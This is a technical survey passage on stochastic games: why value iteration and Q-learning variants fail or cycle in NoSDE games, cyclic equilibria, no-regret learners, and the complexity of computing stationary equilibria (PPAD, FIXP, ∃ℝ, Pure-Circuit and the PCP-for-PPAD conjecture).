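No deterministic stationary profile is an equilibrium. If player 1 always sends, player 2 gets 3/7 in state 2 by sending and only 1/3 by keeping. If player 2 always sends, player 1 gets 1/3 in state 1 by keeping and nothing by sending. If player 1 always keeps, player 2 gets 1/3 by keeping and nothing by sending. If player 2 always keeps, player 1 gets 3/4 by sending and 1/3 by keeping. Any stationary equilibrium must therefore involve randomising, even though the players have no simultaneous moves to hide and see everything.

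These best replies are all strict, so in a stationary equilibrium both players must mix and be indifferent between keeping and sending. Keeping forever gives player 1 a payoff of 1/3 in state 1, so V₁(1) = 1/3. Sending must give the same payoff, so (3/4)·V₁(2) = 1/3 and V₁(2) = 4/9. In state 2, player 1's payoff is 7/12 if player 2 keeps and 1/4 if player 2 sends. These average to 4/9 only if player 2 sends with probability 5/12. Similarly, V₂(2) = 1/3 and V₂(1) = 4/9. In state 1, player 2's payoff is 1/2 if player 1 sends and 1/3 if player 1 keeps, so player 1 must send with probability 2/3. This is the only stationary equilibrium.

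Suppose a learner knows only the exact equilibrium action values. In state 1, keeping and sending are both worth 1/3 to player 1, and player 2 has no choice, so every mixture is an equilibrium of the stage game. The probability of 2/3 serves only to make player 2 indifferent in state 2 and has no effect on player 1's own payoff.

A second game shows that the information is missing from the action values. It differs from the first only in that player 2 receives 1/12 instead of 0 when player 1 keeps in state 1 and when player 2 sends in state 2. Player 2's payoff in state 1 now has to be 5/12 instead of 4/9, so player 1 sends with probability 1/2. All the action values stay the same. For example, sending in state 2 was worth (3/4)(4/9) = 1/3 to player 2 and is now worth (1/4)(1/12) + (3/4)(5/12) = 1/3. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that for every game in this family, another game has the same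 action values but a different equilibrium. They call the family NoSDE games (pronounced "nasty"), for "no stationary deterministic equilibrium".

They suggest that an algorithm that also stored the state payoffs might avoid the problem. For example, V₂(1) = 4/9 and the two action values of 1/2 and 1/3 determine the probability of 2/3. The nonlinear programme and the path methods avoid the problem in this way, because they treat payoffs and policies as separate unknowns.

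### Why value iteration cycles

Value iteration is the same procedure, except that it uses the true table instead of samples and updates every state at once, as Shapley's iteration does. In a turn-based game, the equilibrium of a stage game is the better action of the one player who has a choice, so which equilibrium an algorithm selects matters only when there is a tie.

Start from payoffs of 0 in the game above. In the first update both players keep, because keeping gives them 1/3 at once. State 2 is now worth 0.25 to player 1 and state 1 only 0.083, so player 1 sends in the second update. That makes state 1 attractive to player 2, who sends in the third. State 2 then loses its appeal for player 1, who keeps in the fourth, and player 2 goes back to keeping in the fifth. Both keep again in the sixth, and from then on the updates repeat in groups of five:

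(send, keep), (send, send), (keep, send), (keep, keep), (keep, keep).

No tie ever occurs. Player 1's payoff in state 1 settles into a cycle between 0.43 and 0.57, whereas the stationary equilibrium gives 1/3. Stopping after a fixed number of updates and using the last profile as a stationary one does not help, because a player can still gain up to 0.095 by deviating from (send, keep), 0.333 from (send, send) or (keep, send), and 0.417 from (keep, keep).

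Friend-Q and Foe-Q, which Littman proposed in 2001, do converge, but in this game they converge to profiles that are not equilibria. A player using Friend-Q assumes that the others will act to maximise that player's payoff, so two such players always send. A player using Foe-Q assumes that the others will act to minimise it, so two such players always keep. Correlated-Q, which Amy Greenwald and Keith Hall published in 2003, looks for a correlated equilibrium of each stage game, in which a referee recommends an action to each player and nobody gains by disobeying. Because only one player chooses at a time in this game, Correlated-Q reduces to the same choice of the better action and also cycles.

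### Cyclic equilibria

Zinkevich and colleagues concluded that the problem came from requiring the equilibrium to be stationary. A cyclic policy is a finite sequence of stationary profiles that the players use one per round and then repeat. It is a cyclic equilibrium if no player can gain by deviating at any point in the cycle. A cyclic equilibrium is a special kind of time-dependent equilibrium in which the players need to know only the state and their position in the cycle.

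Value iteration finds one in the game above. Each update computes the best choices for a round that is followed by the rounds from earlier updates, so the players have to use the profiles in reverse order: (keep, send), (send, send), (send, keep), (keep, keep), (keep, keep), and so on. Since every choice is optimal given what follows, this is an exact equilibrium. In their own states, both players always get more than the 1/3 they get in the stationary equilibrium.

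The cycle can be very long. In a talk on the same work, Greenwald, Littman and Zinkevich (2006) used a game in which players A and B take turns to quit or pass. Quitting ends the game, with rewards of 1 for A and −2 for B if A quits, and 2 for A and −1 for B if B quits. (Rescaling these rewards to lie between 0 and 1 would not change the cycles.) The cyclic equilibrium has four profiles at γ = 2/3, eight at γ = 0.9 and 693,149 at γ = 0.999999. Player A prefers to wait for the 2 while its discounted value exceeds 1, which is true for up to about ln 2/(1−γ) rounds, or 693,147 at γ = 0.999999.

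In other games, value iteration may never repeat a payoff vector exactly, but two of its vectors must eventually be close to each other. If the vectors after updates T and T−k differ by at most δ, then the last k profiles in reverse order form a cyclic equilibrium in which no player can gain more than γδ/(1−γᵏ) by deviating. How many updates this takes was an open question. Dividing the range of possible payoffs into boxes with sides of 0.01 gives a crude bound. With ten players and two states there are 10⁴⁰ boxes, so two of the first 10⁴⁰ + 1 vectors must share a box.

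An approximate equilibrium in time-dependent policies does not require a cycle. The players can run value iteration from 0 for T updates, play the resulting profiles in reverse order and act arbitrarily afterwards, as in the truncated policies of Daskalakis and colleagues. No player can then gain more than γᵀ by deviating. At γ = 3/4, this bound is below 0.01 after 17 updates.

Zinkevich and colleagues also measured how often value iteration fails. They generated 1,000 turn-based two-player games for each combination of two to five states and two to ten actions, 36,000 in all, with deterministic transitions, integer rewards from 0 to 99 and γ = 0.75. They ran 1,000 updates on each game. For every combination, value iteration failed to find a stationary equilibrium in at most about one game in eight. In 48 per cent of the failures, no deterministic stationary equilibrium existed, and in the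 rest one existed but value iteration did not find it. If cycles of up to 100 profiles count as convergence, it converged in 99.99 per cent of the games.

Failures were more common when both players acted at once, and they became more frequent as the number of states grew. In 26 per cent of the games with ten states and three actions, none of eight rules for updating the values, including Friend, Foe and five kinds of correlated equilibrium, led to a stationary equilibrium. A rule that picks the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff still reached a cyclic correlated equilibrium about 99 per cent of the time. These are small two-player games, so the percentages are weak evidence about games with many players. Cycling also occurs outside random games, and Gerald Tesauro and Jeffrey Kephart had seen evidence of it in simulated pricing agents in 1999.

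### No-regret learners in the same game

Kash, Sullins and Hofmann (2020), in *Combining No-regret and Q-learning*, returned to the game with sending and keeping. Their method, local no-regret learning, runs a separate copy of a no-regret algorithm in each state instead of solving stage games. A no-regret algorithm chooses actions so that its average reward ends up at least as high as that of the best single action in hindsight. The method updates the action values according to what the players' current policies earn at the next state.

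The experiments used six no-regret algorithms. With each, player 1's average probability of sending converged, and the average action values converged to those of the equilibrium. But only two algorithms reached the equilibrium probability of 2/3. The other four learned the correct action values but the wrong policy, a failure that the 2005 theorem predicts.

One of the two successful algorithms was optimistic multiplicative weights, which raises the probability of actions with high past rewards and counts the latest reward more than once. The other was regret matching++, which Kash and colleagues introduced. It chooses actions in proportion to the sum of their past positive regrets, where an action's regret in a round is how much more it would have earned than the current policy. The current policy converged with both algorithms, but kept cycling around the average with the others. In one-round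 zero-sum games, the optimistic algorithm converges if it counts the latest reward twice, but in this game it had to count it at least three times.

Kash and colleagues also updated only the states that play visited, with a 10 per cent chance of a random action. Both algorithms still converged in the 100 runs they plotted for each. Each learner had access to the other's current policy, which players in a real game would not normally have. Their proofs cover a single player and some settings with changing rewards and fixed transitions, but not stochastic games, where each player's changing policy alters the transitions the others face.

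## Exact and approximate equilibria as computing problems, 2009 to 2025

The learning methods of the 1990s could fail on games with two states, and the path methods slowed sharply with each added player, but this did not rule out a better algorithm. From 2009 on, computer scientists worked out how hard equilibria are to compute, whatever the algorithm. They call an algorithm fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the input. They compare problems by translating one into another. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class translates into it.

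NP, the best-known class of hard problems, is a poor fit for the problem of finding equilibria. It contains the yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly, but a stationary equilibrium always exists, so the answer to whether there is one is always "yes". Deng and colleagues point out that finding an ε-equilibrium is very unlikely to be NP-hard, since this would imply that NP equals coNP, the class of questions whose "no" answers have such proofs. If every NP question could be translated into a game, an ε-equilibrium of that game would prove the answer, whether it was "yes" or "no".

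### Path ends and fixed points

Christos Papadimitriou defined the class PPAD in 1994 for problems whose solutions must exist because a path has to end somewhere. Its standard problem concerns a directed graph whose vertices are the N-bit strings. Two small circuits compute the successor and predecessor of any vertex, so the graph consists of separate paths, cycles and isolated points. The all-zero string starts a path, and the task is to find any other vertex where a path starts or ends. Following the path from the all-zero string always works, but it may take about 2ᴺ steps, and nobody has found a polynomial-time method. Finding specifically the end of that path is PSPACE-complete, which makes it as hard as any problem solvable with polynomial memory.

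Fixed points lead to such paths. One example is the resource game with five players, where everyone takes with the same probability p while the resource is healthy. Nash's function, adapted to stochastic games, raises the probability of actions with above-average gains and lowers the others. Each of the values p = 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1 gets a label, which is the action whose probability the function lowers most among the actions that the players use. The label must be "restrain" at p = 0, because nobody takes, and "take" at p = 1, because everybody does, so it must change somewhere in between. It changes three times, between 0 and 0.01, between 0.11 and 0.12, and between 0.99 and 1, next to the three equilibria at 0, 1/9 and 1.

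With a single number p, repeated halving finds a change of label. With many numbers, the grid divides the space of profiles into small cells, and a cell whose corners carry a full set of labels lies near a fixed point. In 1982, Gerard van der Laan and Dolf Talman published a rule for walking from cell to cell that gives each cell at most one successor and one predecessor. Under this rule, the cells are the vertices of a PPAD graph, and every end of a path other than the known start is a cell near a fixed point.

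Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis introduced the complexity class FIXP in 2010 for exact fixed points. A problem belongs to FIXP if its solutions are the fixed points of a function that a circuit computes from rational constants with addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, maximum and minimum. They proved that the class equals PPAD if the circuit may multiply only by constants. Such a function is piecewise linear and has a fixed point with rational coordinates, which a computer can write down exactly. With unrestricted multiplication, every fixed point may be irrational.

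Filos-Ratsikas, Hansen and colleagues (2021), in *FIXP-membership via Convex Optimization*, distinguish two kinds of approximation. A strong approximation is a point close to an exact fixed point, and a weak one is a point that the function maps close to itself. An ε-equilibrium is a weak approximation. In the ten-player resource game, all-restrain is a weak approximation at ε = 0.026, but a strong approximation must be close to all-take.

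### Hardness from games with one state

A stochastic game with one state is a one-round game that the players repeat, and a stationary profile uses the same mixed actions in every round. When discounted payoffs are multiplied by 1−γ, each player's payoff from a stationary profile equals the one-round payoff, so the stationary ε-equilibria of the repeated game are the ε-equilibria of the one-round game for every γ. An algorithm that finds stationary ε-equilibria of stochastic games therefore also finds ε-equilibria of one-round games.

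Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou, and separately Xi Chen, Xiaotie Deng and Shang-Hua Teng, published the main results on ordinary games in 2009. Finding an exact equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete, and so is finding an ε-equilibrium with more players when ε is one over a polynomial in the size of the game. Etessami and Yannakakis proved that finding an exact equilibrium with three or more players is FIXP-complete. These theorems do not settle the complexity of turn-based games, because in a turn-based game with a single state at most one player has a choice. In 2022, Jin and colleagues, and also Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, proved that finding a stationary ε-equilibrium of a turn-based game is PPAD-hard as well.

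### The size of the input

Polynomial time means time polynomial in the length of the input. When players move simultaneously, the input is the full table of rewards and transitions, which grows exponentially with the number of players, so a polynomial-time algorithm may still take time exponential in that number.

A turn-based game has a short description even with many players. If each of a hundred players controls one state and has two actions there, the game's table has 200 rows, each with a hundred rewards and a hundred transition probabilities, for a total of 40,000 numbers. For these games, a hardness result therefore means that the problem is hard in the number of players. The proofs of membership in PPAD also apply to games that are not written out as tables, including the resource game, because they need only a quick way to compute the expected rewards and transitions under a given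 strategy profile.

### Why ε-equilibria are in PPAD

Deng and colleagues apply a version of Nash's function directly to the players' action probabilities at each state. This avoids converting the stochastic game into an ordinary one by treating every deterministic stationary policy as an action, which would take exponential time because the number of these policies grows exponentially with the number of states. Their proof requires that the function is not too steep and that a profile it hardly changes is an approximate equilibrium.

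They prove that if no probability in the profile changes by more than δ, the function's output changes by at most λδ, where

λ = 9nS²A²R / (1−γ)²,

A is the largest number of actions and R is the largest reward. In the ten-player resource game with γ = 0.9, λ is 144,000. Only the number of digits in λ matters here, and that number is small.

The second fact is easiest to see for the function based on one-step gains, which Jin and colleagues use in one of their two proofs. Let g(b) be player i's gain at a state from choosing b once, or 0 if there is none, and let G be the sum of these gains. The function changes the probability π(b) by (g(b) − π(b)G)/(1+G). Suppose that no probability changes by more than δ. Then:

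- An action without a gain has π(b)G ≤ δ(1+G), so the player hardly uses it unless G is small.
- An action with a gain has π(b)G ≥ g(b) − δ(1+G).
- The player's payoff is the average over the actions they use, so the average gain, Σ π(b)g(b), equals the average loss from the worse actions. A loss is at most 1, so this average is at most the total probability of the actions without a gain.

Multiplying the last relation by G and substituting the other two gives Σ g(b)² ≤ δ(1+G)(A+G). Since G is at most A, no one-step gain exceeds √(2A(A+1)δ). Summing over rounds divides this bound by 1−γ. With two actions and γ = 0.9, a profile is a 0.01-equilibrium if the function moves it by at most 8 × 10⁻⁸.

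Deng and colleagues instead define the gain as what a player gets by choosing b at every visit to the state. This makes the second fact harder to prove, because when a player chooses b with the same probability at every visit, the payoff is not linear in that probability. In the ten-player resource game, a player who takes with probability 0.5 while the others restrain gets 0.517, whereas the average of the payoffs from never taking (0.5) and always taking (0.526) is 0.513. Jin and colleagues report that they could not verify one line of this step in a 2021 draft by Deng and colleagues.

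Their other proof handles permanent changes. If a player gradually shifts from one mixture of actions to another at a single state, the payoff moves in only one direction. At a fraction θ of the way, the change in payoff lies between (1−γ)θ and θ/(1−γ) times the total change. Jin and colleagues call this pseudo-linearity. It can fail when a player changes policy at several states at once, so they first split each player into one player per state. An ε(1−γ)/S-equilibrium of the split game is an ε-equilibrium of the original. PPAD membership therefore does not depend on the disputed line.

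The remaining step is to choose a grid. Deng and colleagues make every probability a multiple of 1/d, with

d = 32A⁵R³(λ+1)L² / (1−γ)⁵,

where 1/L is the ε they want on the scale without the factor 1−γ. For a 0.01-equilibrium of the ten-player resource game on the normalised scale, L is 10 and d is about 1.5 × 10¹⁵, a number of 51 bits. A profile consists of 20 such numbers, so about 1,000 bits name a grid point, and there are about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. PPAD allows this, since it requires only short names and quickly computable neighbours. Halving ε adds just two bits to each number, so the problem stays in PPAD even when ε is exponentially small. Jin and colleagues state their theorem only for ε and 1−γ that are at least one over a polynomial, but the bounds for their one-step function allow the same grid argument. Membership in PPAD does not provide a practical algorithm, of course, because the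 path may pass through a large share of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ cells.

### Exact equilibria and FIXP

Nash's function with one-step gains can also be used to show that finding an exact equilibrium is in FIXP. Its fixed points are exactly the stationary equilibria, and it can be computed with the operations FIXP allows. Elimination solves the linear equations for the payoffs V(π) using only the four arithmetic operations. It never divides by zero, because the diagonal entry in each row of I − γP̄ is larger than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries. Computing the gains from these payoffs takes only arithmetic and a maximum with 0.

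Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues proved membership in FIXP by a more general route that follows Takahashi's existence proof. Their function acts on triples made up of a guess at the payoffs and two stationary profiles. Finding each player's best actions is a linear programme, which they solve inside the circuit with a reusable component called the OPT-gate. The OPT-gate needs to be correct only at a fixed point, because the circuit's output is not used anywhere else. Ordinary games are the case S = 1 and are already FIXP-hard, so computing exact stationary equilibria of n-player stochastic games is FIXP-complete.

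### Irrational equilibria

A two-player zero-sum stochastic game with simultaneous moves can have an irrational value even when its parameters are rational. In the game of guessing between two doors, suppose that a right guess at the second door still pays 1 but ends the game. With γ = 0.9, the matrix game has 0.1 + 0.9v and 0.1 on its diagonal and 0 elsewhere. Its value v solves 0.9v² + 0.11v − 0.01 = 0, so v = (√481 − 11)/180, or about 0.061.

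Hansen and Nie proved that two-player turn-based games always have a rational stationary equilibrium if the rewards, transition probabilities and discount factor γ are rational, and that finding one is PPAD-complete. They look for the equilibrium payoffs first. In a state that player 1 controls, player 1's payoff must be the value of the best action. Player 2's payoff there can be anything between the least and the most that player 1's best actions give player 2, since player 1 can mix those actions in any proportion. A piecewise linear function can express these conditions. Given the payoffs, linear inequalities determine the probabilities with which the players choose their actions.

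With three players, one mixture has to give the right payoffs to two other players at once, and the conditions multiply unknown probabilities by unknown payoffs. Hansen and Nie built a three-player game G(a) for every integer a ≥ 1, with γ = ½, in which this leads to √a. The players take turns in a circle to pass or stop. Passing pays nothing. When a player stops, that player gets 1, the previous player in the circle gets 2H, the next one gets 4L, and all later rewards are 0, where

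L = 22 − 162a/7 and H = 162a/7 − 13.

For a = 2, the previous player gets about 66.6 and the next one loses about 97.1. (Shifting and rescaling the rewards to lie between 0 and 1 would not change the equilibrium.)

No player can pass or stop with certainty. If a player is sure to stop, the previous player does better by passing and collecting 2H one round later. If a player is sure to pass, the previous player does better by stopping, because the player after next might stop, which would leave the previous player worse off, and a full round of passes only delays the reward. So if one player's choice were certain, every player's would be, and stopping and passing would alternate around the circle, which is impossible with three players.

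All three must then mix and be indifferent. Let x₂ and x₃ be the probabilities that players 2 and 3 pass. Stopping is worth 1 to player 1, and passing must be worth the same:

1 = (1−x₂)H + x₂(1−x₃)L + x₂x₃/8.

The last term is the case in which everyone passes and player 1 faces the same choice three rounds later. The equation determines x₃ from x₂, and the other players' equations link the remaining pairs by the same formula. Applying the formula three times leads back to the starting probability, which only two numbers can satisfy. At least two of the three probabilities are therefore equal, and the formula then makes all three equal. For a = 2, the common probability x solves

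1367x² − 3224x + 1808 = 0,

and the only root between 0 and 1 is x = (1612 − 252√2)/1367, or about 0.9185.

This is the game's only stationary equilibrium, so no algorithm can write its probabilities as exact fractions. But fractions can express an approximate equilibrium. If every player passes with probability exactly 0.9185, no player can gain as much as a millionth on the normalised scale by deviating.

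### Four players and sums of square roots

A fourth player can turn such games into a comparison of square roots. Hansen and Nie start from positive integers a₁, …, a_k and t and take one copy of the game for each aⱼ. The fourth player makes no choices in the copies but gets 1, 2 or 4 when player 1, 2 or 3 stops, which cancels the discounting within the first three rounds. The fourth player's payoff in the j-th copy is then a rational number plus a rational multiple of √aⱼ. At the start, the fourth player chooses between a fixed reward and a lottery over the copies. With suitable odds and a suitable fixed reward, the lottery is better exactly when √a₁ + … + √a_k is greater than t. An exact equilibrium therefore reveals which is larger. (The case of equality is easy to check beforehand.)

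Nobody has proved that polynomially many digits are always enough to compare a sum of square roots with an integer. Asadi and Chatterjee (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, describe whether this comparison is in NP as a long-standing open problem. The comparison would be in NP if finding exact equilibria of four-player turn-based games were in PPAD, because a computer can check solutions of PPAD problems in polynomial time. In November 2026, OpenAI released a linear programming algorithm whose number of operations does not depend on the size of the numbers. Elder (2026), in *Square-root comparison, Turnpike, and exact semidefinite feasibility*, explains that this does not settle the comparison because writing x ≥ √a as a linear constraint would put the square root itself into the input.

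The table lists what these results imply for games with general rewards when ε is part of the input.

| Type of game | Exact stationary equilibrium | Stationary ε-equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous moves, two players | in FIXP, at least as hard as comparing sums of square roots | PPAD-complete |
| Simultaneous moves, three or more players | FIXP-complete | PPAD-complete |
| Turn-based, two players | PPAD-complete | PPAD-complete |
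| Turn-based, three players | in FIXP, may be irrational | PPAD-complete |
| Turn-based, four or more players | in FIXP, at least as hard as comparing sums of square roots | PPAD-complete |

The entry for two-player games with simultaneous moves comes from Etessami and Yannakakis, who proved the square-root result for zero-sum games. Hansen and Nie leave open whether turn-based games with three or more players are FIXP-hard.

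### Equilibria with payoffs in a given range

People often want an equilibrium with a particular property, such as one that gives every player in the resource game at least 0.4. With up to nine players, a stationary equilibrium in which everyone restrains does this, but with ten or more no stationary equilibrium does. Because an equilibrium with the required property may not exist, the argument against NP-hardness does not apply to deciding whether there is one.

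Kristoffer Arnsfelt Hansen and Steffan Sølvsten showed in 2020 that this question is complete for ∃ℝ, the existential theory of the reals, in turn-based games on graphs. ∃ℝ is the class of problems that reduce to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Hansen and Sølvsten's games have no discounting, and players receive payoffs only when play reaches a final vertex. The question is also in ∃ℝ for discounted games, because the stage-game conditions on payoffs and probabilities are polynomial inequalities. ∃ℝ contains NP, and *∃ℝ ⊆ CH* (2026) places it in the counting hierarchy, a family of classes based on counting solutions that lies inside PSPACE.

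In *ε-Stationary Nash Equilibria in Multi-player Stochastic Graph Games* (2025), Asadi, Brice and Thejaswini relaxed the question for the same graph games. Their algorithm must output "yes" if an exact stationary equilibrium meets the payoff limits, and "no" if no ε-equilibrium meets them to within ε. Either output is acceptable in all other cases. The ten-player resource game with a minimum payoff of 0.4 and ε = 0.03 is one of these cases, since all-restrain is a 0.026-equilibrium but no exact equilibrium meets the minimum.

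The difficulty is that the equilibrium may need extremely small probabilities. Asadi and colleagues give a five-player example in which some are double-exponentially small, on the order of 1/2^(2ᵐ), where m grows with the size of the game. Such a number takes about 2ᵐ digits as an ordinary binary fraction. Floating-point form stores only a few leading digits and the exponent, which has about m digits. Asadi and colleagues prove that rounding the probabilities to this form turns an exact equilibrium into an ε-equilibrium and changes the payoffs by at most ε.

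The algorithm guesses a profile in floating-point form, then checks each player for profitable deviations with one call to a solver for NP problems. This puts the relaxed question in NP with access to such a solver, a class that most researchers believe is smaller than PSPACE. The question is still NP-hard, so tolerating an error of ε does not remove the extra difficulty from the payoff limits. Without the restriction to stationary policies, the exact question is undecidable, even with ten players.

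### Two players with opposed interests

Approximating the value of a two-player zero-sum game is easy when γ is not too close to 1, because Shapley's iteration needs about ln(1/ε)/(1−γ) steps. But a discount factor of 1−10⁻¹⁵ takes only a few characters to write down, and an error of 0.01 then requires about 4.6 × 10¹⁵ steps. Hansen and Nie report that approximating the values is in UEOPL, a class inside PPAD for problems with a unique solution. Finding optimal stationary policies exactly is in FIXP and at least as hard as comparing sums of square roots, but its precise complexity is open.

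Turn-based zero-sum games have optimal policies without randomness, and the problem of solving them is in both NP and coNP. No polynomial-time algorithm is known (*Smoothed analysis of policy iteration and value iteration*, 2026). In October 2026, however, OpenAI released an algorithm for the version with long-run average payoffs that takes 2 to the power O((log L)²) steps, where L is the length of the input. This is more than any polynomial but far less than exponential. The bound carries over to discounted games through earlier reductions between the two kinds of game. *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) cites these reductions and describes OpenAI's algorithm. It also gives an algorithm that takes polynomial time for any γ below 1 if the number of states where chance decides the next move is fixed. With general rewards, two-player turn-based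 games are PPAD-complete, so an algorithm as fast as OpenAI's for those games would solve every problem in PPAD equally fast.

Asadi and Chatterjee proved in November 2026 that a computer can check an approximate value of a game with simultaneous moves in polynomial time, given a suitable short certificate. The result covers long-run average payoffs and discount factors double-exponentially close to 1. Earlier methods needed an NP solver to check the value.

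## Hardness at constant error, 2022 to 2026

The hardness results in the previous section let ε shrink as the game grows, but players who would ignore a gain of 0.0005 do not need such precision. Fixing ε makes the problem easier in one-round games with two players, where an algorithm from 2003 finds ε-equilibria for any fixed ε in far less than exponential time. It does not help in stochastic games as long as the policies have to be stationary.

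### Circuits with loops

Daskalakis and colleagues proved in 2022 that for some constant ε > 0, finding a stationary ε-equilibrium from every state is PPAD-hard, even in turn-based games with two players and γ = 1/2. They did not give a value for ε. Also in 2022, Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford proved the same for games in which the number of players grows with the number of states.

Both proofs start from generalised circuits, which, unlike ordinary circuits, may contain loops. Each node holds a number between 0 and 1, and each gate prescribes the value of one node. A gate can fix the value at 0 or 1, set it to a weighted sum of two other nodes (cut off at 0 and 1), or set it according to which of two nodes is larger. The task is to find values that satisfy every gate to within ε. This is a fixed-point problem because the loops prevent computing the values in order. Aviad Rubinstein proved that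 this problem is PPAD-complete for some constant ε.

Each gate of the circuit becomes a gadget in the game, a small group of states whose rewards and transitions force the players to imitate the gate. The value of a node becomes the probability that a player chooses action 1 in a certain state. If every state has its own player, the gadgets fit together easily, which gives the theorem with many players. With only two players, each controls many states, and the rewards that make one gadget work can interfere with another. Daskalakis and colleagues therefore rewrote the circuit so that they could divide its nodes between two players without such conflicts, which takes up much of their proof.

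In 2025, Hansen and Nie gave a much shorter proof with an explicit constant, showing that finding a stationary ε-equilibrium from every state is PPAD-hard for every ε below (3−2√2)/288, about 0.0006. The result again holds for two players and γ = 1/2, even when the players strictly alternate and each has at most two actions.

### How an approximate equilibrium computes a gate

Hansen and Nie start from Pure-Circuit, a problem that Argyrios Deligkas, John Fearnley, Alexandros Hollender and Themistoklis Melissourgos introduced in 2022. Each node now gets one of three values, 0, 1 or "undecided", and there are three kinds of gate:

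- NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0.
- OR outputs 1 if either input is 1, and 0 if both are 0.
- PURIFY has one input and two outputs. It copies a 0 or a 1 to both outputs, and if the input is undecided, at least one output must still be 0 or 1.

In all other cases the output may be anything. The problem remains PPAD-complete when the nodes fall into two groups and every gate has its inputs in one group and its outputs in the other.

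In the game, every node is a state, and each player controls one of the two groups. Whoever moves gets no reward in that round. Action 1 gives the other player a reward of 1, and action 0 gives them nothing. Let p be the probability of action 1 at a node. The node counts as 0 if p is at most 0.049, as 1 if p is at least 0.931, and as undecided in between.

Take a NOT gate with input u, which player 2 controls, and output v, which player 1 controls. In v, action 0 leads to u, and action 1 leads to an exit, where player 1 gets a single reward of, say, 0.65 and all later rewards are 0. Counting v as round 1, a reward in round 2 has weight 1/4 at γ = 1/2, so the exit is worth 0.65/4 = 0.1625 to player 1. Going to u is worth at least p_u/4, and can be worth more because the game may continue after u. Player 1 earns nothing in their own states, so any further rewards come in rounds 4, 6, 8 and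 so on, with weights 1/16, 1/64, 1/256, ..., which add up to 1/12, or about 0.083.

Now suppose the players use a 0.0005-equilibrium from every state. If u counts as 0, going there is worth at most 0.049/4 + 0.083, or about 0.096, which is at least 0.066 less than the exit. Player 1 then loses at least 0.066 × (1−p_v) by not always taking the exit. This loss cannot exceed 0.0005, so 1−p_v is below 0.008 and v counts as 1. If u counts as 1, going there is worth at least 0.931/4, or about 0.233, which is 0.07 more than the exit. By the same argument, p_v is below 0.008 and v counts as 0. The NOT rule therefore holds in both cases.

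Any exit reward between 0.42 and 0.88 works for the NOT gate, but the OR gate allows a much narrower range. In the OR gate, action 1 leads to one of the two input states with equal probability, and action 0 leads to the exit. If both inputs count as 0, action 1 is worth at most 0.096, as before. If only one input counts as 1, the random choice between inputs halves its effect, and action 1 may be worth as little as 0.931/8 = 0.116. The exit's value must lie between these two numbers with some margin on each side. An exit reward of 0.43, worth 0.1075, leaves margins of about 0.012 and 0.009, which is just enough at ε = 0.0005. This gate limits Hansen and Nie's constant to 0.0006.

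For PURIFY, each output state offers a choice between going to u with action 1 and taking an exit, with an exit reward of 0.88 for the first output and 0.44 for the second. The first output therefore counts as 0 whenever p_u is at most 0.49, and the second counts as 1 whenever p_u is at least 0.49, so at least one output is always decided. If u itself counts as 0 or 1, both outputs agree with it.

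A 0.0005-equilibrium of the whole game therefore directly gives a solution of the circuit. By contrast, a 0.5-equilibrium is trivial to find at γ = 1/2. If every player takes the action with the highest immediate reward for themselves, a deviation can improve only the later rounds, which have a total weight of 0.5. Hansen and Nie call their constant "still quite small" and leave raising it as an open problem.

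### When only an average over starting states counts

The argument requires the equilibrium condition at every state, because player 1's loss at v must be small when play starts at v. An equilibrium from a start distribution limits only the average loss over starting states. Daskalakis and colleagues explain why this weaker version matters for learning. If play from the start distribution hardly ever reaches a state, the players cannot learn from experience what to do there, so a learning algorithm can at best find an equilibrium from that distribution.

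An ε-equilibrium for a uniformly random starting state among S states is an Sε-equilibrium from every state, so Hansen and Nie's theorem implies hardness for every ε below 0.0006/S. Daskalakis and colleagues had already proved hardness at ε = c/S, for some constant c, in 2022. In a game with a million states, the 0.0006/S threshold rules out fast algorithms only for ε below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ and leaves open whether they exist for larger ε.

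If instead a player's average gain over the starting states may be as large as 0.000005, however many states there are, that player's gain can exceed 0.0005 at up to 1 per cent of the states. With two players, up to 2 per cent of the states may break their gate's rule, which is 20,000 states in a game with a million.

Ignoring a small fraction of the gates could make the problem much easier. In some circuits, one can find a few gates whose removal breaks every loop. The remaining nodes can then be computed one after another, and the result satisfies every gate except possibly the removed ones. A hardness proof therefore needs circuits that stay hard no matter which small fraction of the gates one ignores.

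### The PCP-for-PPAD conjecture

In 2015, Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein conjectured in *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?* that for some positive constants ε and δ, it is PPAD-hard to find values for a generalised circuit that satisfy all but a fraction δ of the gates to within ε. The conjecture's name, "PCP for PPAD", alludes to the theorem on probabilistically checkable proofs (PCPs). By this theorem, any proof of an NP statement can be rewritten so that a checker who reads only a few randomly chosen places will probably notice if it is wrong. The three researchers saw the many known PCP constructions for NP as circumstantial evidence for the conjecture. The main obstacle was that these constructions rely on discrete constraints, while the gates of a generalised circuit are continuous.

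Daskalakis and colleagues proved that if the conjecture is true, finding a stationary ε-equilibrium from a start distribution is PPAD-hard for some constant ε, again with two players, alternating control of states and γ = 1/2. In *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (2026), Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues, who had introduced Pure-Circuit, discussed two objections to such conditional results. The conjecture might be false, or a direct proof might make it unnecessary. The latter had already happened once, when Rubinstein directly proved a result for two-player one-round games that he, Babichenko and Papadimitriou had hoped to derive from the conjecture. Deligkas and colleagues found a market problem that is PPAD-hard if and only if the conjecture is true, and showed that the conjecture can be stated equally well with Pure-Circuit.

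OpenAI proved the conjecture in September 2026, in *The PCP-for-PPAD conjecture: A quasilinear reduction*. Panageas, Shein and colleagues (2026) note in *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland–Zeckhauser Models* that this is the stronger form requested in 2015. A quasilinear reduction turns a path-following problem of size n into a circuit whose size is at most n times a power of log n. The theorem of Daskalakis and colleagues uses their Conjecture 5.2, which requires only a polynomial-time reduction, and they point out that the quasilinear version implies it.

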